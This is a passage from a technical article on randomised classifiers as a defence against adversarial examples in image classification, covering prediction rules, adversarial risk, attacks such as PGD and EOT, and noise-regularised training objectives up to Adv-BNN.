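# Randomised classifiers and training on the expected loss over noise, as a defence against adversarial examples

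## What a randomised classifier is and what it means to attack one

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A randomised classifier adds fresh random noise to its parameters (or to the input or its internal signals) each time it makes a prediction, then returns the class with the highest score, so two predictions on the same photograph can differ. Since the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers have studied such models as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong.

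Researchers disagree about what the noise achieves. Some report that learned noise improves both accuracy and robustness. Others have proved that noise limits how much an attacker can gain. Still others trace the robustness to another part of the model or its training, and find that the randomness does little except interfere with the robustness test. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what counts as the classifier's prediction and what the attacker knows about the noise.

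### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) was an early report of adversarial examples in deep networks. It presented them as a puzzle, because a network that generalises well to new images should not have an image it gets wrong right next to almost every image it gets right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions. If an attacker can change every coordinate of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$, they can lower a linear score $w \cdot x$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of coordinates. Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

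Whether a classifier is robust depends on which changes the attacker may make, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the norm and the radius in the definition of an adversarial example. Papers in this literature usually use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so this radius means that no colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a given attack, norm and radius, and is hard to interpret unless all three are stated.

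The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the image or at a random point near it, moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss $\ell$, and pulls the result back into the allowed region whenever it has left:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

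The same paper turned the attack into a defence. Adversarial training runs PGD on each training image and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed copy, so that training approximates the problem

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained this way. That figure has held up unusually well. Croce and Hein (2020) tested the defence with stronger attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and still measured 44%. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) lists adversarial training and smoothing a classifier with random noise as the two broad templates for robustness. It also gives the common complaint that adversarial training protects against the attacks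 its designers anticipated but may fail against a new one.

### The definition, and where the noise goes

Write $f_k(x; \theta)$ for the score that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to class $k$. The randomised classifier is

$$h(x; \eta) = \arg\max_k f_k(x; \theta + \eta), \qquad \eta \sim q_\phi,$$

where $q_\phi$ is the noise distribution and $\phi$ collects its parameters, such as the noise scale $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise. The designer may set $\phi$ by hand or let training choose it together with $\theta$, by minimising the loss averaged over the noise plus a regularisation term. One noise draw $\eta$ fixes one ordinary deterministic classifier. Over all the draws, an input $x$ has a label distribution

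$$p_k(x) = \Pr_\eta\left[h(x;\eta) = k\right].$$

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomised classifier as a map from inputs to probability distributions over labels. A deterministic classifier is the special case that puts all the probability on one label.

The definition adds noise to the parameters, but much of the literature adds it elsewhere. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) introduced a "noise layer" that adds random numbers to its input. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, used the same formula for inputs, weights and internal activations. They added Gaussian noise to every entry of an array, using the array's own standard deviation and scaling the noise by a coefficient that the network learns. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network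 Robustness* (2026) added noise to activations, with a covariance based on how those activations differ between clean and modified inputs.

The parameter version covers these cases because of a one-line identity. Let $a$ be the signal that enters a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, and add noise $z$ to it. Then

$$W(a + z) + b = Wa + (b + Wz).$$

The layer's output is exactly what it would have been had the signal arrived clean and the bias received the noise $Wz$. The bias is one of the parameters, so this is parameter noise. Noise on the input is the same identity with $a = x$ and $W$ the first layer. The left-hand side is, symbol for symbol, the model that Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, place at the end of their network, with $z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$. The bias noise then has covariance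 $W \Sigma W^\top$, which means that independent noise on the signal generally turns into correlated noise on the bias. A convolutional layer normally reuses one bias at every position of the image, so there the identity needs a separate noisy bias for each position. (Defences that randomly crop, rotate or recompress the image are not additive noise and fall outside the formula, though the definitions of risk below apply to them too.)

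The reverse translation is looser. Noise $E$ on the weights gives

$$(W + E)a + b = Wa + (b + Ea),$$

and now the equivalent bias noise depends on the signal. If the entries of $E$ are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, each output receives noise of standard deviation $\sigma\|a\|$, so a longer signal gets louder noise. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) used this kind of rewriting, from noise on weights to noise on each example's activations, to obtain training gradients with lower variance. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) goes a step further and treats weight noise and bias noise as interchangeable, on the assumption that the incoming signal has about the same average size for every input. That is reasonable for natural inputs. An attacker is under no obligation to respect it, and the example at the end of this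 section has an attacker who lengthens the signal precisely to make the noise louder.

### What counts as the prediction

There are at least three ways to get a label from $h$, and papers differ in which one they mean by a "stochastic" or "randomised" classifier.

The single-draw prediction samples $\eta$ once and returns $h(x;\eta)$. The same image can therefore get different labels on different queries, and accuracy varies from run to run. Croce and Hein report means and standard deviations over five runs for this reason.

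The averaged prediction averages the scores over the noise before picking a label, $\arg\max_k \mathbb{E}_\eta[f_k(x;\theta+\eta)]$. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, define the prediction of a stochastic classifier this way. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly for a deep network, so in practice classifiers use a mean over a finite number of draws of $\eta$. The prediction therefore stays somewhat random, and an attacker who prepares a perturbation on one set of draws will face a different set at prediction time.

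The majority-vote prediction is the label that the classifier returns most often across random draws, $\arg\max_k p_k(x)$. Randomised smoothing uses this rule, usually with noise added to the input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) both define their smoothed classifier this way. With more than two classes, the most frequent label may not have a majority.

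Averaging and voting can give different predictions. Suppose three equally likely draws give "cat" the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, with the rest going to "dog". Cat wins the vote two to one, but dog has the higher average probability, 0.57 against 0.43, because the third draw gives dog a probability of 0.9.

A vote can also have a different error rate from a single draw. It can be wrong on an input only if at least half of the draws are wrong there, so its error rate is at most twice that of a single draw. The single draw's error rate has no such limit relative to the vote's, since the vote would never make a mistake even if 49% of the draws were wrong on every input. Statistical learning theory calls the expected error of a single draw the Gibbs risk. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) relates the Gibbs risk to the risk of any one deterministic classifier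 by splitting the inputs into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, and measuring the error of the random draws on each part. Neither risk can be calculated from the other alone, because the relation also depends on how much the mistakes of the random draws and the deterministic classifier overlap.

In the limit of infinitely many draws, the averaged and majority-vote predictions are deterministic functions of $x$, so an attacker who knows $\theta$ and $\phi$ has all the information needed to compute them. Any robustness they have comes from how averaging changes the function, not from unpredictability. Of these rules, only the single draw uses randomness that stays hidden from the attacker, however much computation the attacker has.

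### Risk, and whether the attacker sees the draw

For a deterministic classifier the 0/1 loss on an input is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pinot and colleagues extend it to a randomised classifier by taking the expectation over the noise, which gives the probability of a wrong label. Averaged over the data this is the risk,

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\Pr_\eta\left(h(x;\eta) \ne y\right)\right],$$

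and the adversarial risk lets an attacker first choose the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \Pr_\eta\left(h(x+\delta;\eta) \ne y\right)\right].$$

The supremum is outside the probability over $\eta$, so the attacker chooses one $\delta$ before the classifier draws its noise. This matches the threat model in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), where the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the distribution of the noise, but not the draw at test time.

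Now suppose that the attacker does see the draw, perhaps because the defender fixed the random seed and the seed leaked. The attacker can then fit a perturbation to each draw separately, and the supremum moves inside:

$$R_{\mathrm{seen}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\sup_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{h(x+\delta;\eta) \ne y\}\right].$$

This risk, $R_{\mathrm{seen}}$, is never smaller than $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$. For any allowed $\delta$ and every $\eta$, the loss at $\delta$ is at most the largest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause for that $\eta$. Taking the expectation over $\eta$ preserves the inequality. The right-hand side does not depend on $\delta$, so the bound also holds for the $\delta$ that maximises the expected loss, which gives $R_{\mathrm{adv}} \le R_{\mathrm{seen}}$. The difference between the two is how much lower the defender's risk is when the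 attacker cannot see the draw of $\eta$.

It can be worth a lot. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a small case on the real line. Half of the data sits at 0 with label −1, and the other half splits evenly between −1 and +1 with label +1. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, another only to the right of 1/2. Each has a risk of 1/4 without an attacker and of 1 with one, since the attacker pushes the points at 0 into the region marked +1 and pulls the outer points in to 0. Now toss a fair coin between the two classifiers at each prediction. The outer points are still lost, but a point at 0 has to go left or right before the coin lands, and it ends up on the wrong side only half of the time. The adversarial risk falls to 3/4. An attacker who sees the coin first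 is back at 1, so here the secrecy accounts for the whole gain. (One should not read too much into the example. A rule that answers +1 everywhere has an adversarial risk of only 1/2, so the coin toss beats its own two ingredients but not every deterministic classifier.)

Meunier and colleagues prove that an attacker gains nothing by choosing perturbations at random when the classifier's noise distribution is fixed, because the average damage from several perturbations cannot exceed the damage from the most harmful one. Repeated attempts do help, if the application allows them. An attacker who can submit the same altered image $n$ times and needs only one wrong answer succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the probability of an error on one draw of the noise. Adversarial risk as defined above counts only one attempt.

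### Attacking a random target in practice

PGD needs a gradient, and *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that a randomised network has a distribution of gradients rather than a single one. A step computed from the gradient on one noise draw suits that draw but may be useless on the next. The classifier then looks robust even though there are adversarial examples all around the input. This is a form of gradient masking, the general name for defences that give the attacker misleading gradients.

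The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT: average the gradient over many noise draws before each step. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented it for a different purpose. They wanted physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle, and they 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle from most viewpoints, by sampling new viewpoints and lighting at every step of the optimisation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then turned the method on randomised defences. It rests on the fact that the gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient,

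$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\ell(x, y; \theta+\eta)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y; \theta+\eta)\right],$$

so a mean over enough sampled gradients points in the direction that raises the expected loss. How many are enough depends on the model. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that their results stopped changing at about 40 draws and used 50. The quantity inside the average needs some care as well. Däubener and Fischer note that for the common cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss on averaged scores is not the average of the gradients on single draws. An attack on the averaged prediction and an attack on a single draw are therefore different computations. Whether EOT actually defeats randomised classifiers is a separate, empirical matter.

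AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is the standard set of attacks for comparing defences. It has four: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, one that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one that uses only the classifier's scores, not gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. For randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and let the gradient-free attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 predictions. They also dropped the smallest-perturbation attack, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can restore the original label. However, AutoAttack was built for deterministic models, and *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that AutoAttack's standard mode with 10-sample EOT was much weaker than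 a plain EOT attack on models that randomly transform their inputs.

All these attacks search for the supremum in $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$, but none is guaranteed to find it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the true value, and a weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is.

### A linear classifier worked through

Most of these distinctions already show up in two dimensions. Take a classifier that answers +1 when $w \cdot x > 0$ and −1 otherwise, with noisy weights $w \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$, where $\mu = (2, 0)$ and $\sigma = 1$. The input is $x = (1, 1)$ and its label is +1. The score $w \cdot x$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu \cdot x = 2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|x\| = \sqrt{2}$, so one draw is right with probability

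$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu \cdot x}{\sigma \|x\|}\right) = \Phi(1.414) = 0.921,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The vote goes by whether this exceeds one half, which depends only on the sign of $\mu \cdot x$. Majority vote, averaged prediction and the noise-free classifier with weights $\mu$ therefore always agree here. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) uses both facts, the normal formula for a single draw and the match between the vote and the mean weights. All three of those deterministic rules get $x$ right.

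Suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5. An attacker who ignores the noise and uses only the mean weights lowers the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, because its mean weight is zero. At $(0.5, 1)$, a draw is right with probability 0.814. Raising the second coordinate does not change the mean score, but it lengthens the input and so increases the variance of the score. The best perturbation therefore gives $x' = (0.5, 1.5)$, where a draw is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2.5}) = 0.736$. The vote is still right, because $\mu \cdot x'$ is still positive.

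An attacker who sees the draw does slightly better still. For given weights, a draw is correct under every allowed perturbation only if it classifies both $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ correctly, which happens with probability 0.731.

With a limit of 1.5, the attacker can make the first coordinate negative, which makes the vote wrong. Larger noise would now help the defender, so the attacker sets the second coordinate to zero to keep the noise small. At $x' = (-0.5, 0)$, a single draw gives the right answer with probability $\Phi(-2) = 0.023$.

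| $\ell_\infty$ limit | Majority vote | One draw, attacker ignores the noise | One draw, attacker accounts for the noise | One draw, attacker sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 0.5 | right | 0.814 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| 1.5 | wrong | 0.186 | 0.023 | 0 |

So noise lowers accuracy inside the margin, where the noise-free classifier would always have been right, and raises it slightly beyond the margin, where the noise-free classifier would always have been wrong. That gain depends entirely on secrecy, as the zero in the last column shows. An evaluation whose attacker ignores the noise would also overstate the gain by a factor of eight here, giving an accuracy of 0.186 instead of the true 0.023.

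Averaging over the noise does not automatically fix that. An attacker who follows the gradient of the expected logistic loss, as an EOT attack might, finds the best perturbation at the limit of 0.5. The logistic loss is convex, so a wider spread of scores raises its mean, and the averaged gradient pushes the second coordinate up even though the gradient at the mean weights is zero in that coordinate. At the limit of 1.5 the averaged gradient still pushes the second coordinate up when it should push it down. The attack ends at $(-0.5, 2.5)$, which maximises the expected loss but not the probability of error, and a draw is still right there with probability 0.347.

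The amounts lost and rescued both depend on $\sigma$. As long as the draw stays secret, no input can bring the chance of a right answer below $\Phi(-\|\mu\|/\sigma)$, whatever the attack's limit. Doubling $\sigma$ to 2 raises this floor from 0.023 to 0.159, but lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.921 to 0.760 on the unaltered input and from 0.736 to 0.624 under the best attack with a limit of 0.5. Less noise is always better on any input that the mean weights classify correctly. If training could adjust $\sigma$ on such data, it would shrink $\sigma$ towards zero unless something in the objective prevented it.

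## The training objective: expected loss over the noise plus a regularisation term

The usual training objective for a randomised classifier fits the parameters $\theta$ and the noise distribution $q_\phi$ together:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim q_\phi}\left[\ell(f(x;\theta+\eta),y)\right] + \lambda R(\theta,\phi).$$

The first term is the expected loss. $R$ is the regularisation term, which acts on the weights or the noise, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

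The adversarial version also lets an attacker perturb each training input:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim q_\phi}\left[\ell(f(x+\delta;\theta+\eta),y)\right]\right] + \lambda R(\theta,\phi).$$

The maximum is outside the expectation over $\eta$, as in $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$, so a single perturbation has to raise the average loss over all the draws. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) and *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) put the maximum inside instead. That version is easier to compute, because each attack is on an ordinary deterministic network. It is also never smaller than the version with the maximum outside, for the same reason that $R_{\mathrm{adv}} \le R_{\mathrm{seen}}$, and it trains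 the classifier against an attacker who sees the draw.

### Why cross-entropy stands in for the error rate

The defender wants to minimise the probability of a wrong label, $\Pr_\eta(h(x;\eta)\ne y)$. Under Gaussian noise this probability usually varies smoothly with $\theta$, but the 0/1 loss on any one draw of the noise is constant except where the label flips. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so backpropagating through a sampled draw gives no information about how to change $\theta$.

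In an appendix to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) show how to get from this loss to one that a network can train on. They work with noise on the input, but the argument is the same for noise on the parameters. It starts from the log-probability of a right answer,

$$\log \Pr_\eta\left[h(x;\eta)=y\right] = \log \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_k f_k(x;\theta+\eta)=y\}\right].$$

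The first step replaces the indicator with the softmax probability of the right class, $s_y(\eta) = e^{f_y}/\sum_k e^{f_k}$, which is close to 0 or 1 when one score is far above the rest. The second step uses Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so $\log \mathbb{E}[s_y] \ge \mathbb{E}[\log s_y]$, or with the signs reversed

$$-\log \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[s_y(\eta)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[-\log s_y(\eta)\right].$$

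The expected cross-entropy loss, on the right, is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged probabilities, on the left. Training can lower this bound using estimates from single draws of the noise.

The gap can be large. Suppose again that three equally likely draws give "cat" the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and that the image shows a cat. The averaged probability is 0.433, which gives a loss of 0.836, whereas the expected loss is 1.108. The one bad draw contributes more than two thirds of the expected loss. Training on the expected loss therefore pushes the classifier towards being right on every draw, which averaging or voting doesn't require.

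The softmax step is an approximation, but cross-entropy also gives a rigorous upper bound on the error rate. If the classifier returns the wrong label on a given noise draw, it assigns the right class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The probability of error is therefore at most the expected cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$. This holds for every perturbation $\delta$, including the worst one, which PGD may miss.

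The noise in training should also match the noise at prediction. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that a classifier provably gets right within a given radius) fell when the two differed, and that training with too little noise seemed worse than training with too much. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), which studies weight noise with a view to analog computer chips, likewise reports that over-regularised training with random weight perturbations reaches minima that generalise better. It recommends changing the perturbation strength on a schedule during training.

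### One training step

If $\sigma$ is learnable, training needs the derivative of a random sample with respect to the scale of its distribution. The reparameterisation trick provides this derivative by writing the noise as $\eta = \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$. All the randomness is then in $\varepsilon$, and the noisy weights $w = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ are a differentiable function of $\theta$ and $\sigma$. One step of adversarial training on a batch of images then goes as follows.

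1. Draw $\varepsilon$ and set $w = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$.
2. Attack each image with PGD on the loss at $w$, with a new draw at every PGD step or an average over several draws.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed, draw $\varepsilon$ again and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate to get $g = \nabla_w \ell$. The gradient in $\theta$ is $g$, and the gradient in each weight's $\sigma$ is that weight's $\varepsilon$ times its entry of $g$.
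5. Add the gradient of $\lambda R$ and update $\theta$ and $\sigma$.

If the loss tends to rise in the direction of the sampled noise, the gradient with respect to $\sigma$ is positive on average, so the update reduces $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ must stay positive, implementations often store and update $s = \ln\sigma$ instead.

Most implementations use one draw of the noise for the whole batch, since the network holds only one set of weights at a time. The gradient is still unbiased, but a larger batch doesn't average out the noise, because every image shares the same $\varepsilon$. For example, take a single weight with loss $\ell(w) = \tfrac12(w-a)^2$ and noise centred on $a$. The gradient in $\sigma$ on one draw is $\sigma\varepsilon^2$, which has mean $\sigma$ and standard deviation $1.41\sigma$, whatever the batch size. With a separate draw for each of 128 images, the standard deviation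 would drop to $0.125\sigma$. The local reparameterisation trick provides separate draws by moving the noise from the weights to each image's activations.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Jin and colleagues use one draw per batch for the attack and argue that there are plenty of batches. At 128 images per batch, one pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes about 390 draws.

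### What the noise adds to the loss

For small noise, a Taylor expansion shows what the averaging does. Write $g$ and $H$ for the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the loss at $\theta$, and let $\eta$ have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[\ell(\theta+\eta)] \approx \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\eta]^\top g + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\eta^\top H \eta\right] = \ell(\theta) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H).$$

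The linear term drops out because the noise has mean zero. If the noise is independent across weights and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for each, the extra term is $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$, which is the total curvature of the loss. Training on the expected loss is therefore roughly the same as training on the ordinary loss with a penalty on curvature, so it favours wide, flat minima over narrow ones.

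The approximation can be accurate even when the noise is not small. For the linear classifier with mean weights $(2,0)$, noise scale 1 and input $(1,1)$, the logistic loss without noise is 0.127. The curvature term adds 0.105, giving 0.232, compared with an exact expected loss of 0.241.

A network can reduce this penalty by making its scores less sensitive to the weights or by becoming more confident. Confidence helps because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the scores has trace $1-\sum_k s_k^2$, which falls from 0.5 for an even split between two classes to 0.02 when one class has 99% of the probability. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) adds the noise directly to the scores, so only greater confidence can reduce the penalty, and derives a similar curvature term. (Its expansion omits the factor ½, which only rescales $\sigma^2$.) With the noise switched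 off at prediction time, the paper reports that PGD with cross-entropy loss succeeds on 12% of attempts. Very confident scores also shrink the gradient that this attack follows, so gradient masking may explain part of the low success rate. Weight noise can also increase confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which it drove sigmoid output units towards saturation.

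The curvature penalty has an ancestor in work on noisy inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, expanded the squared error of a network $y(x)$ whose inputs receive noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Two extra terms appear, one with squared first derivatives of the network and one with second derivatives multiplied by the prediction error. The second can be negative without limit, which would make it useless as a penalty. But at the minimum the network output matches the average target up to terms of order $\sigma^2$, so the prediction error averages out and the second term is negligible. What remains is

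$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{k,i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

a penalty on how sharply the outputs respond to the inputs. Statisticians know penalties on derivatives as Tikhonov regularisation. For cross-entropy Bishop obtains the same squares, each divided by $y_k(1-y_k)$.

This discourages the sharp responses to the input that adversarial examples exploit, but random noise changes the output much less than an attacker can. For a linear score on 3,072 coordinates with weights of equal size $c$, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each coordinate typically moves the score by $\sigma c\sqrt{3072}$, while an attacker who can move each coordinate by $\epsilon$ can move it by $3072\,\epsilon c$. With $\sigma = \epsilon$, the attacker moves the score about 55 times as far. This is a reason to keep the maximum over $\delta$ in the objective rather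 than rely on noise alone.

Jin and colleagues turn the expansion into a training algorithm. They add terms for the first- and second-order effects of small weight noise, with $\sigma = 0.01$, to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, with a large residual network and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.0% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.0% to 54.2%. With a stronger baseline, both accuracies rose by about one point. Training took about 40% longer and used twice the memory. The finished network has no noise in it, so the improvement cannot come from hiding the random draw and would have to come from the smoother training. However, the gains are small, and the robust accuracies are for the best checkpoint.

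### Why learned noise collapses

The same expansion explains why a learned noise scale tends to zero. In the one-weight example with $w = m + \sigma\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12(w-a)^2\right] = \tfrac12(m-a)^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2.$$

The noise adds $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ to the expected loss and brings no benefit. The gradient with respect to $\sigma$ is $\sigma$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step reduces $\sigma$ by a tenth, and after 22 steps it is below 10% of its initial value.

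Without an attacker, any randomised classifier has at least one draw of the noise whose training loss is no higher than the expected loss. This is because the expected loss is an average of the losses of many deterministic networks, one for each draw, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. The same argument applies when the maximum over $\delta$ is inside the expectation, because each draw then has its own adversarial loss and the objective is still an average over draws. In both cases, the objective favours a randomised classifier over the best of its deterministic draws only if $R$ rewards randomness.

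With the maximum outside, noise can pay for itself, at least in terms of errors. The perturbation that defeats one draw may do nothing to another, as in the coin-toss example by Meunier and colleagues. But cross-entropy can hide this benefit. It is a convex function of the weights and biases in a network's last layer, so by Jensen's inequality zero-mean noise there cannot lower the expected loss at any $\delta$, and cannot lower the maximum over $\delta$ either. Consider the linear classifier once more, on the attacked input $(-0.5, 0)$ that its mean weights get wrong. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ lowers the probability of error from 1 to 0.977, yet it raises the expected logistic loss from 1.313 to 1.338. Gradient descent on that loss would remove noise that was doing some good. (Noise in earlier layers escapes this argument, since the loss is not convex in their weights.)

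The objective therefore needs a term that penalises small $\sigma$. The simplest is $-\lambda\ln\sigma$, which goes to infinity as $\sigma$ goes to zero. The part of the objective that depends on $\sigma$ becomes $\tfrac12\sigma^2 - \lambda\ln\sigma$, whose derivative $\sigma - \lambda/\sigma$ is zero at $\sigma = \sqrt\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda = 0.04$ gives $\sigma = 0.2$. If the loss has curvature $h$ instead of 1, the minimum is at $\sigma = \sqrt{\lambda/h}$, so a weight in a direction with 100 times the curvature gets a $\sigma$ one tenth as large.

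### What the regularisation term can be

Papers on randomised classifiers use several kinds of $R$, which have quite different effects on the noise. The table shows the result of each for the one-weight example with $\lambda = 0.04$, and then for a weight that doesn't affect the loss.

| Regularisation term | $\sigma$ when the curvature is 1 | $\sigma$ when the weight does not matter |
|---|---|---|
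| Weight decay, $\tfrac12 m^2$ | 0 | stays where it started |
| Entropy reward, $-\ln\sigma$ | 0.2 | grows without limit |
| Divergence from the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ | 0.196 | 1, the prior's own scale |
| Hard bounds, $0.1 \le \sigma \le 1$ | 0.1, the lower bound | stays where it started |

Weight decay acts on $\theta$ only and leaves the noise to collapse. It suits designs in which the noise scale is fixed by hand.

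The entropy reward is named after the entropy of a Gaussian, which is $\ln\sigma$ plus a constant. SE-SNN, a stochastic network that learns its own noise, uses such a reward. For correlated noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the reward is $\tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma$, and minimising $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ln\det\Sigma$ gives $\Sigma = \lambda H^{-1}$. The noise is therefore larger in directions where the loss curves less.

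However, an entropy reward on its own can be increased without changing any prediction. In the linear classifier, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the ratio of the mean weights to the noise, so doubling both increases the reward but leaves that probability the same. The objective therefore also needs some limit on the size of the weights.

Divergence from a prior includes both. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and for Gaussian noise around a weight $m$ and a prior $\mathcal{N}(0, s_0^2)$ it is

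$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{s_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + m^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac12.$$

The regularisation term contains a reward for entropy, a penalty on large $\sigma$ and ordinary weight decay. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) has a similar balance in matrix form, where the divergence includes the trace of a covariance matrix minus the logarithm of its determinant. For a single variance $r$ this is $r - \ln r$, which is smallest at $r = 1$ and tends to infinity as $r$ approaches zero.

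Eustratiadis and colleagues reward alignment between the noise and the classifier's weights, so their objective depends on the noise's direction as well as its size. Other methods, such as the random-weight method CTRW, set hard bounds on $\sigma$. Wherever the loss pushes $\sigma$ down, it ends up at the lower bound, so the designer has in effect chosen the noise scale.

An alternative is not to learn the noise covariance by gradient descent. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* fits the covariance first and then retrains the classifier with it held fixed. Training therefore cannot shrink the covariance to reduce the loss, but the covariance may not suit the retrained classifier because it is never updated.

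### The Bayesian version: Adv-BNN

The best-known method that uses the adversarial objective with a divergence term is Adv-BNN, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2018). A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$ and updates it on the data to a posterior. The exact posterior is out of reach for a large network because its normalising constant is an integral over all the weights, so one fits a simpler distribution $q$. Liu and colleagues use an independent Gaussian for each weight with its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $e^{s_i}$, and the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, s_0^2 I)$. Ordinary variational training would minimise the expected negative log-likelihood plus the divergence from the prior. Adv-BNN inserts an attacker:

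$$\min_{\mu,s}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\left[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i+\delta_i, w)\right] + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

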